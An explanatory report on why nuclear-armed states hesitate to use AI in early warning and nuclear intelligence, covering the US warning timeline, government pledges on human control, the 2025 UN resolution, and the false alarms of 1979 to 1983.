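# Why states hesitate to use AI in nuclear intelligence and early warning

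## How nuclear warning and nuclear intelligence work, and where AI could be used

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack in the minutes after launch and assessing what it is. Nuclear intelligence means finding, tracking and judging other states' nuclear weapons, programmes and intentions, over hours to years. Both feed into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state warns, directs and controls its nuclear forces. Nine states have such forces: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), all nine have shown interest in bringing advanced AI into their armed forces. Most are more guarded about using it to warn of a nuclear attack or to judge a rival's nuclear forces. This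 reticence, a reluctance in words or in practice to rely on AI for a task, can apply to one task and not another.

### From launch to leader

Most public detail about warning concerns the United States; Russia and China publish much less. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) describes minute by minute what would happen after Russia launched a land-based missile at the United States.

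About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the missile's engine, which burns for four to seven minutes. The data go at once to warning teams at several sites, most importantly NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches North American airspace, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, those teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to brief the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly civilian deaths in Russia. Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen. For American land-based missiles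 to leave their silos before the Russian warheads arrive, the president must decide by about minute seventeen.

The teams have three minutes between the satellite's signal and their first report. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. The government released the instruction in redacted form and may since have replaced it. Detection is picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or the glare of the sun. Discrimination is working out whether the launch threatens the United States or its allies. According to CNN (2018), staff do this by looking at the launch site, the likely type of missile, its path and peak height, and the possible targets along the way. Notification is passing the result to command centres.

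According to the same instruction, staff can adjust the balance between catching real events and sending mistaken reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, the United States wants the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones, because a needless run to the shelters does little harm. For an attack on North America, it wants unambiguous warning. Hayes writes that in peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a short-range missile report, so that nobody sends one by accident. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

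*On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists by Peter Hays (a different author from Hayes), gives the warning time as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a submarine-launched one. The table compares the timing of Blair's steps with a 30-minute flight by a land-based missile and an assumed 12-minute flight by a submarine missile to a target near the coast.

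| Step | Minutes after launch | Minutes left, land-based missile | Minutes left, submarine missile (assumed 12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume | 1 | 29 | 11 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 26 | 8 |
| Officers notify the president | 4–9 | 21–26 | 3–8 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 20–21 | 2–3 |
| Ground radar confirms | 10–15 | 15–20 | 0–2 |
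| President gives the order | 17 | 13 | none |
| US land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 3–8 | none |

The last column is only an illustration, and it is somewhat too pessimistic about radar. Coastal radars watch for missiles launched from nearby waters, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes, and would probably detect one sooner than the table allows. Stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection, according to Blair. The human steps are harder to shorten. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) estimate that crews need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order after receiving it. In the table's submarine missile case, the president has less time than that left when the briefing begins.

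Even with a land-based missile, the president has little time to think. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three of the thirty minutes at best. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes, from minute ten to minute seventeen, but radar confirmation may come as late as minute fifteen. A president who waited for it would have about two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's estimate.

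### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The American system looks for the same attack in two physically different ways. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars detect the echo from the missile in flight. Warning staff call this dual phenomenology. Space Operations Command's *HQ Space Delta 4* (2022), a mission directive for the US Space Force's missile-warning units, states that neither the satellites nor the radars can give unambiguous warning of a strategic attack by themselves.

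The reasoning is that different sensors fail for different reasons. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can look like an engine plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. A faulty radar may show objects that are not there, but the fault produces no heat for the infrared sensor to detect. Suppose, as an invented example, that satellites and radars are each fooled on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both would then be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly every 2,700 years. This calculation holds only if the causes of error are unrelated, which would not be true of a fault in one computer that handled both streams of data. This matters for AI because one of its most popular proposed uses is to merge the streams.

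The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, describes the rule as a requirement that two sources confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. The rule does not delay the first call to the president. In Blair's timetable, the president hears of the attack several minutes before any radar has detected it, and Hays thinks a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president. For part of the half-hour, then, the most senior people in the chain are relying on heat signatures detected by satellite and on what they already believed about the other side.

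### Launching early or waiting

The hurry comes from launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate based on sensor data, before the incoming warheads land. In Blair's timetable, American missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads arrive. Lewis calls this option launch under attack, but Hays uses that term for waiting until the first warheads have exploded. Hays also describes riding out the whole attack before retaliating, and says that the United States deliberately leaves open which course it would take. China is building a posture similar to launch on warning, which the Jamestown Foundation calls "early warning counterstrike." The danger of launch on warning is that a state may act on a false alarm, and there have been several false alarms.

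A state can risk waiting if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The usual example is a missile submarine on patrol, which could still fire even if an enemy destroyed every silo and bomber base on land.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) draws its definition from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that the balance is stable only when neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first. Two rivals with well-hidden submarines meet that condition. If one learned to find the other's submarines, the other would have a reason to fire before losing them. States use nuclear intelligence to judge whether such submarines can be found.

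### The slower work of intelligence

US doctrine lists "situation monitoring" among the functions of nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gives the official definition as collecting, assessing and sharing information on forces and possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events of interest. In practice, some analysts study satellite photographs for new silos or unusual traffic around a warhead store, while others work on intercepted communications and radar emissions. Together they build up a picture of how many weapons a rival has, where it keeps them and what it is developing.

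Nuclear intelligence used to be very slow. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American aircraft photographing Soviet forces on the island and senior officials hearing about it, according to McDonnell and colleagues. Analysts first had to receive the film, process it and interpret it, partly with a room-sized computer that estimated the length of missiles from their pictures.

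Mobile weapons are harder to target than buildings. An overhead photograph of a missile truck shows only where the truck was when the photograph was taken. Horowitz and colleagues point out that to attack a mobile launcher, whether a truck or a submarine, a state must find it and then track it until the attacking weapon arrives. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to do this for nearly all the rival's launchers at once.

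The hardest job is judging intent. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, notes that deciding whether a detected launch is a genuine threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation. This judgment draws on both intelligence and early warning. Hays describes a hypothetical crisis in Europe in which Russia puts its strategic forces on heightened alert and disperses its mobile missiles, while US satellites register ambiguous heat signatures. The same signatures would be much less worrying in a calm period.

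### Three kinds of computing

"AI in nuclear warning" can mean several things, the oldest of which is rule-based automation. Programmers write instructions in advance, for example to report a launch if a heat source of a certain brightness moves in a certain way. In the late 1950s the United States began using a computer network called SAGE to match radar tracks of Soviet bombers and direct interceptors towards them. Hays describes the same approach in early missile-warning radars, whose computers filtered cluttered returns, and in the infrared satellites of the 1970s. SIPRI reports that warning systems still rely on rule-based software, which identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators for validation. Engineers can trace what such a program did and why, but it handles new situations poorly because it has only the rules its programmers thought to write.

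Machine learning produces software by fitting a model to data. Engineers run an algorithm over a large set of examples, such as thousands of satellite images that people have labelled "launcher" or "lorry". The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels well. The finished model then applies those parameters to new images. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, so the method is good at recognising complicated patterns in pictures, sound and radio signals, but it also depends heavily on the examples.

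Large language models are also built with machine learning. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text and can then adapt them to a specialist field with much less data. A classifier in a warning centre might return a label and a score, such as "missile, 93 per cent", while a language model could read a hundred intelligence reports and write a one-page assessment, or draft options for a commander. People may therefore receive its output as prose that already contains judgements.

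Because of these differences, saying that a state does or does not use AI in early warning is usually uninformative. Nearly every modern system uses rule-based AI, and the current debate is about machine learning and language models.

### What supporters hope to gain

Supporters see the most potential for machine learning in detection and discrimination. Agahi describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag a sensor whose readings have an odd pattern, so that operators consider an equipment fault before a Russian attack. Hays says such software might help rule out space debris and solar reflections.

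Merging data from many sensors is the more ambitious aim. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, was inviting bids for software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that it should combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports, and issue alerts with a confidence score. It should display results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The unit wants it to be able to run with an analyst taking part, with a human supervising, or fully automatically. Peck describes it as a missile-defence project and does not mention nuclear command, but Agahi cites it as a sign of what the military is exploring for early warning.

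Later in the warning chain, when commanders confer, some hope AI could give them better advice. Hays imagines tools that work like a very fast war game, drawing on databases and written intelligence to suggest how an adversary might respond to a given American move. McDonnell and colleagues add software that would generate options and weigh their risks for the president. They also report an idea from the analyst Jaganath Sankaran for a system that would argue, despite overwhelming fear, that an attack is not happening. By contrast, they cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who called in 2019 for an AI-based command system to make up for shrinking attack times. Luke O'Brien replied that AI as a decision-maker would be a "recipe for disaster".

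AI is attractive for intelligence work because satellites now collect more images than people can look at. A model can search all of them for a new silo or a convoy leaving its garrison. SIPRI reports that India plans 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, and that the US agency responsible for satellite imagery is paying for large amounts of labelled data to train such models. Language models could summarize written intelligence reports. Shanahan thought the models of 2025 were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions, but he expected their output to inform those decisions anyway, through routine assessments written elsewhere in government.

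The benefit that supporters mention most is more time for leaders. McDonnell and colleagues write that AI could provide this by bringing the warning forward and by speeding orders to the crews. Hays writes that if the software were well designed and well run, clearer data could leave room for a longer conference with more people in it. But McDonnell and colleagues also warn that if the United States, Russia and China all use AI to decide and act faster than their rivals, the leaders of all three could end up with less and less time.

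On Blair's figures, AI could save little time at the start of the warning process. The satellite already detects the plume at about minute one and the teams report by minute four, so software that assessed the data instantly would save about three minutes. The next few minutes are spent getting people to the telephone. Sending and carrying out the order takes 5 to 15 minutes, so more time could be saved there, though going faster at that point also leaves less chance to stop a mistake. A very high-confidence alert at minute two would help the president only if someone were willing to act on it, or to stand down because of it, before the radars had reported, which would mean relaxing the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree.

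AI would probably help more in intelligence than in early warning, because a day's notice that a rival is dispersing its missiles is more useful than any time saved in the half-hour after launch. But software that could give that notice by tracking a rival's mobile launchers could also help to target them. Shanahan warns that if a state lost confidence in its ability to retaliate, deterrence would weaken and the incentive to strike first would grow.

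## What nuclear-armed states have said and done

Most government promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to use the weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India have publicly said that people will make that decision. They have been vaguer about AI's role in the advice those people receive. None has publicly promised to keep machine learning out of attack warning or nuclear intelligence, and all but China have argued at the United Nations that AI could bring benefits.

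### How far the promises reach

The Biden administration made the broadest promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In military usage, a human in the loop has to act before a process can continue, while a human "on the loop" supervises a process that continues unless that person stops it.

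"Executing" covers the officers who send the order and the crews who carry it out. Taken literally, "informing" starts much earlier and covers the warning teams' reports, Strategic Command's briefing and the intelligence that shapes both.

The US commitment to keep a human in the loop for "critical" actions would still allow a great deal of AI. If software classified a heat signature as a missile and an officer read the result and passed it on, the United States would have kept its word, whether the officer had studied the raw data for two minutes or glanced at a score for two seconds. The government also decides for itself which actions are "critical".

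France, the United Kingdom and the United States made almost the same commitment in a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement", whereas the Posture Review promised a human in the loop. The working paper's wording does not specify whether the person must act or only supervise. A French diplomat repeated it at the United Nations in October 2025, after the Biden administration had ended, on behalf of all three governments, which describe it in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) as a "long-standing commitment".

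When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was narrower than the longer formula because it left out "informing and executing". The UN General Assembly quoted the Biden-Xi statement a year later in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, by the American defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), still calls the statement a valuable first step, because China publicly agreed that humans must keep control. But China has not accepted the longer formula. In September 2024 it attended a summit on military AI in Seoul and did not endorse the closing document, which contained that formula. The document covered many other matters, so China may have had other reasons.

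The United States has not always insisted on the longer formula either. The State Department included it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then left it out of the version that other states endorsed that November. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to match the Western promise. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that he spoke about keeping the decision to deploy nuclear weapons out of reach of autonomous AI. The article does not mention the information on which a president would base that decision.

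The US Congress has focused on the last steps before a nuclear launch. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". A bill introduced in both houses in 2023 would have gone further by barring funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. Neither text restricts software used to warn the president that an attack has begun.

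The table shows whether these texts cover each of the four tasks that might involve AI. "Partly" means that the wording covers only some of the task, or covers it only if read broadly.

| Text | Launch decision and its execution | Advice to leaders | Attack warning | Intelligence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" | Partly |
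| French, British and US formula, 2022 and 2025 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" | Partly |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Decision only | No | No | No |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal year 2025 | Mainly execution | No | No | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Even the "yes" entries need careful reading, because states have not agreed on what the terms mean. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI study of official statements and expert writing, finds broad agreement that humans should stay involved in nuclear decisions. But states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight, and one government may take "human control" to mean a person in the loop while another takes it to mean a person on the loop. States also define NC3 differently.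 American usage includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and directing forces, while in China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications in command-and-control systems. A promise about "NC3" could therefore apply to an American warning satellite but not to a Chinese one.

### The vote at the United Nations

In October 2025 Mexico asked the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to demand human control over all of NC3. The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted the resolution, which is not legally binding, on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

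The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine states that voted against the resolution: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, calls this outcome unsurprising. It still seems odd at first, since five of the nine had already accepted human control in some form.

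In the resolution, the Assembly demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their NC3, including any systems that use AI, but it does not ask for a ban on AI in nuclear command. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies and doctrines confirming that they will maintain this control and that NC3 systems using AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put those policies into effect.

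According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico assured the committee that the draft would set up no new mechanism and cost nothing. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had conceded so much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they voted no because the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The complaint is probably sincere, but it cannot by itself explain their votes, because other countries shared it and did not vote against. Australia and Switzerland both wanted more about the opportunities but voted in favour, although Switzerland also found the text too vague about what human control means for nuclear weapons. Japan abstained, citing the balance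 between risks and opportunities.

A likelier obstacle, though none of the three governments gave it as a reason, is that the resolution asked for more than they have promised. They have promised human involvement in actions they consider critical, while the Assembly asked for human control over whole systems and for published doctrines that "operationalize" it, or turn the principle into working rules. A government that published such rules would reveal something to its rivals about how its warning system works, and would find it harder to change the rules later.

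Russia's objections were more fundamental. Its delegate argued that states should discuss nuclear AI as part of strategic stability as a whole, and mainly among those that possess nuclear weapons. He called the initiative premature because governments share no definition of AI or human control and could therefore interpret any declaration differently. Su and colleagues also point to the lack of shared definitions, but they treat agreeing on them as a task for governments, whereas Russia treated their absence as a reason to vote no. Russia's argument would imply that the Biden–Xi statement was premature too.

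India explained its abstention in more detail than China or Pakistan. It said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, that AI might have positive effects on NC3, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. This was the clearest defence of using AI in nuclear command that any nuclear-armed state gave during the debate. Before the vote, Israel and North Korea explained their votes on several other nuclear resolutions but did not mention this one.

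A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed on the same day by 167 votes to 5. Among the nuclear-armed states, only Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it. France and the United Kingdom, which had voted against the nuclear text, neither opposed this one nor abstained. So they objected to outside demands about nuclear command, but not to UN debate on military AI in general. The United States objected more broadly. It had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but in 2025 its delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, as Klare reports.

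The Assembly put nuclear AI on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. Outside the Assembly, at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 states committed to abolishing nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

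### What the United States is doing

American practice is easiest to examine because Congress holds public hearings and the Pentagon advertises many of its contracts. This practice follows much the same pattern across the four tasks as the promises do.

The United States has given no public sign that it wants AI to make any decisions about launching nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a military intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. He was enthusiastic about using AI for advice, and said his command was developing decision-support tools, with humans in charge, to help leaders respond to complex situations when time was short. Strategic Command's policy is therefore to keep humans making the decisions while using AI to help them decide faster.

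The record on attack warning is mixed. The United States is replacing much of its NC3, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernising command, control, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years. Engineers could add machine learning to the new satellites, radars and data links, though most of this money will buy other things. Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false tracks and the Defense Innovation Unit's data-merging engine show which uses attract interest, but neither is evidence that a machine-learning model now contributes to the warning teams' confidence report.

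In the most recent outside assessment, from June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote that bringing AI into nuclear operations was one concern among many for the Pentagon and was "clearly taking a back seat". They said work had not stopped, citing the use of AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Such software protects the network that carries a warning but does not assess whether the warning is true. The Pentagon was focusing mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

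Scharre and Depp's account is good evidence that the Pentagon has been slow to adopt AI in nuclear operations, but weaker evidence about why. They describe the Pentagon's priorities and do not claim that it is holding back out of fear. An organisation may put off a project because it fears the results, because it has more urgent work, or because its old equipment cannot run the new software.

The United States is buying and using AI for intelligence analysis as fast as it can, and it has no declared policy of treating nuclear subjects separately. The same satellite images may show both a rival's tank depot and its missile garrison, so an agency that trains a model to find vehicles in them would have to take deliberate steps to stop analysts from using it on missile launchers. Any hesitation must therefore come later, when someone decides how far to rely on the result.

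### The other eight states

The public record contains far more about the other nuclear-armed states' positions than about their programmes. In the table, "nothing reliable" means that no dependable public evidence shows whether the state uses machine learning for nuclear early warning or nuclear intelligence.

| State | Declared position | Vote on the 2025 resolution | What is public about practice |
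|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Regards declarations on the subject as premature while states lack shared definitions | Against | Tests Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that runs without a crew; nothing reliable on warning or intelligence |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained | Chinese scholars discuss the risks of AI in nuclear control; nothing reliable on what the forces use |
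| United Kingdom | Joint formula with France and the United States; human political control at all times | Against | Operates a radar at Fylingdales that feeds the US warning network; nothing reliable on AI in warning |
| France | Joint formula with the United Kingdom and the United States | Against | Nothing reliable |
| India | Humans would decide on use; AI might improve NC3 | Abstained | Plans 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, according to SIPRI; nothing reliable on their nuclear role |
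| Pakistan | No detailed national policy on AI in NC3 | Abstained | Nothing reliable |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons; no declared policy on AI in NC3 | Against | Uses AI to help find conventional targets; nothing reliable on nuclear tasks |
| North Korea | No declared policy on AI in NC3 | Against | Nothing reliable |

In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain's Ministry of Defence promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It thus reserved the right to use AI around the weapons while ruling out giving up control of them. Other governments probably hold much the same position, but few have stated it as plainly.

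Another difficulty is telling AI apart from other kinds of automatic response. Under a law North Korea adopted in 2022, its forces are to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may describe a machine, or it may mean that officers have standing orders. Russia inherited a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built decades before modern machine learning. Its purpose was to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. Neither case shows how a state would use AI to decide whether an attack was real.

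China's silence about how it uses AI in these systems in practice matters most for the comparison with the United States, because China is building a new early-warning system while the United States is modernising an old one. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar of cyberspace governance, who warns that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency. His article shows that Chinese experts know about the problem, but there is no public information about what the engineers have done to address it.

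### Whether the caution is real

Many people who follow the subject would deny that these states are holding back. The Arms Control Today editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) argues that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to put AI into both conventional systems and nuclear command. On this view, the promises of human control distract from what the armed forces are building.

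In the editorial, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, calls for new restraints but names no nuclear programme in any of the three countries. He also puts conventional and nuclear systems in one sentence, although the public evidence for the two is very different. "Racing" is a fair description for conventional forces. Scharre and Depp had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about American nuclear operations three months earlier, and their account is more specific because it distinguishes between uses of AI. There is too little evidence to settle the question for Russian and Chinese nuclear operations.

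Kimball argues more convincingly that a promise to keep a human in the loop is not enough. Leaders give up little by promising to make the launch decision themselves, since hardly any would want to hand it to a computer, and outsiders cannot check whether they keep the promise. The launch pledges are therefore poor evidence that states are limiting their use of AI in warning or intelligence.

These promises are not quite empty. If they meant nothing, Russia could have made the same promise years ago and avoided criticism, and China need not have waited until November 2024. Governments evidently expect others to hold them to such statements, at least a little, which is why they argue over the wording. That may also be why the promises say so little about early warning and intelligence. A government that wanted only to look responsible could have promised to keep AI out of early warning as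 well. Because governments have left these tasks out, or covered them with a word like "critical", they can still use AI there without breaking any promise. They have said too little about these tasks to be accused of hypocrisy over them.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because governments classify the details of warning systems and the public record can be many years behind. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed was about fifteen years old. An American warning centre could easily be running a classified trial of machine learning that appears in no public document. Replacing the main warning software would be harder to hide, since it would involve contractors, budgets and retraining staff at several sites, so it is reasonable to believe that the United States has not done this. For the other eight nuclear-armed states, a lack of public evidence means very little, because their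 governments would publish nothing whether or not they had made such changes.

AI could also enter nuclear warning without secrecy or bad faith. An armed force might adopt an AI program for missile defence, find that it works, and then share its output with the nuclear warning teams because they already watch many of the same sensors. The broad Western formula would permit this as long as a person stayed involved. Su and colleagues expect states to keep leaning towards deeper integration in the hope of strategic advantage, whatever they say about human control.

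States have therefore expressed the most reluctance about the uses of AI they had least reason to adopt. The United States has also shown reluctance in practice on attack warning, where adoption is slow, though the causes are uncertain. There is little reluctance to use AI in intelligence analysis, and some of the results will reach the people who judge warnings. Shanahan expects this to happen through routine assessments. By the time an assessment reaches a commander, it may be hard to tell which sentences began as a model's output.

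## False alarms in the past and the arithmetic behind them

Nuclear warning systems raised false alarms long before anyone proposed adding machine learning to them. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers falsely indicated several nuclear attacks, and duty officers had a few minutes to recognize each error. They succeeded every time, mostly by checking the warning against something else they knew. Anyone who wants software to take over more of that work has to explain how it would have recognized those errors as reliably.

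### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Operators had seen false warnings before, but according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), this one had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. It looked convincing because it was a test scenario written to resemble such an attack.

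GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had got into the computers that handled live warnings. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

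American officers dealt with possible attacks through three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers at the main command posts held a missile display conference when a sensor picked up something odd. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. On 9 November the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, but nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces.

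In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which the White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown described how the alarm ended. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The officers declared the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system.

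### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the errors were random, both in where they fell in the message and in which command post received them.

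Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the worst of these alarms from declassified documents. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2.27 the SAC duty officer sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. At 2.31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon duty officer convened a missile display conference at 2.39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2.49. Pacific Command then launched its airborne command post. SAC ended its alert at 2.58.

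Officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow a pattern expected of an attack, and different posts were looking at different numbers. NORAD's own screen never showed an attack because, as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains, it received its data by a route that bypassed the faulty equipment. As a result, the people best placed to judge the warning could not see what their own system was sending to everyone else.

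The alarm lasted half an hour and rose a level, which is odd given that nobody believed it. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous", and he seems to be right, since NORAD had already said more than once that there was no attack. He suspects that the officers were following checklists that didn't cover what to do when they no longer trusted the machine.

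The chip had already failed for six seconds on 28 May, when one screen showed 2,020 missiles and another 9,000. It failed again on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault. SAC's crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although a programmer's fix was supposed to have caught the error and everyone knew that the system was unreliable. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, he had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting them, under most conditions.

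Investigators disagreed about how dangerous this had been. Senators Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war. GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports the senators on the risk of a launch, because nobody convened the conference that would have included the president. But the senators also asked, without finding an answer, whether the officers could have recognised a real attack amid the stray data.

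### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and four more reports followed.

The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at the moment of the alarm. The satellite was designed to view the missile fields from a very shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But high clouds, above most of the air, could have reflected sunlight to the satellite. The reported launches would then have been different clouds catching the light one after another. They call this a guess, though a well-supported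 one.

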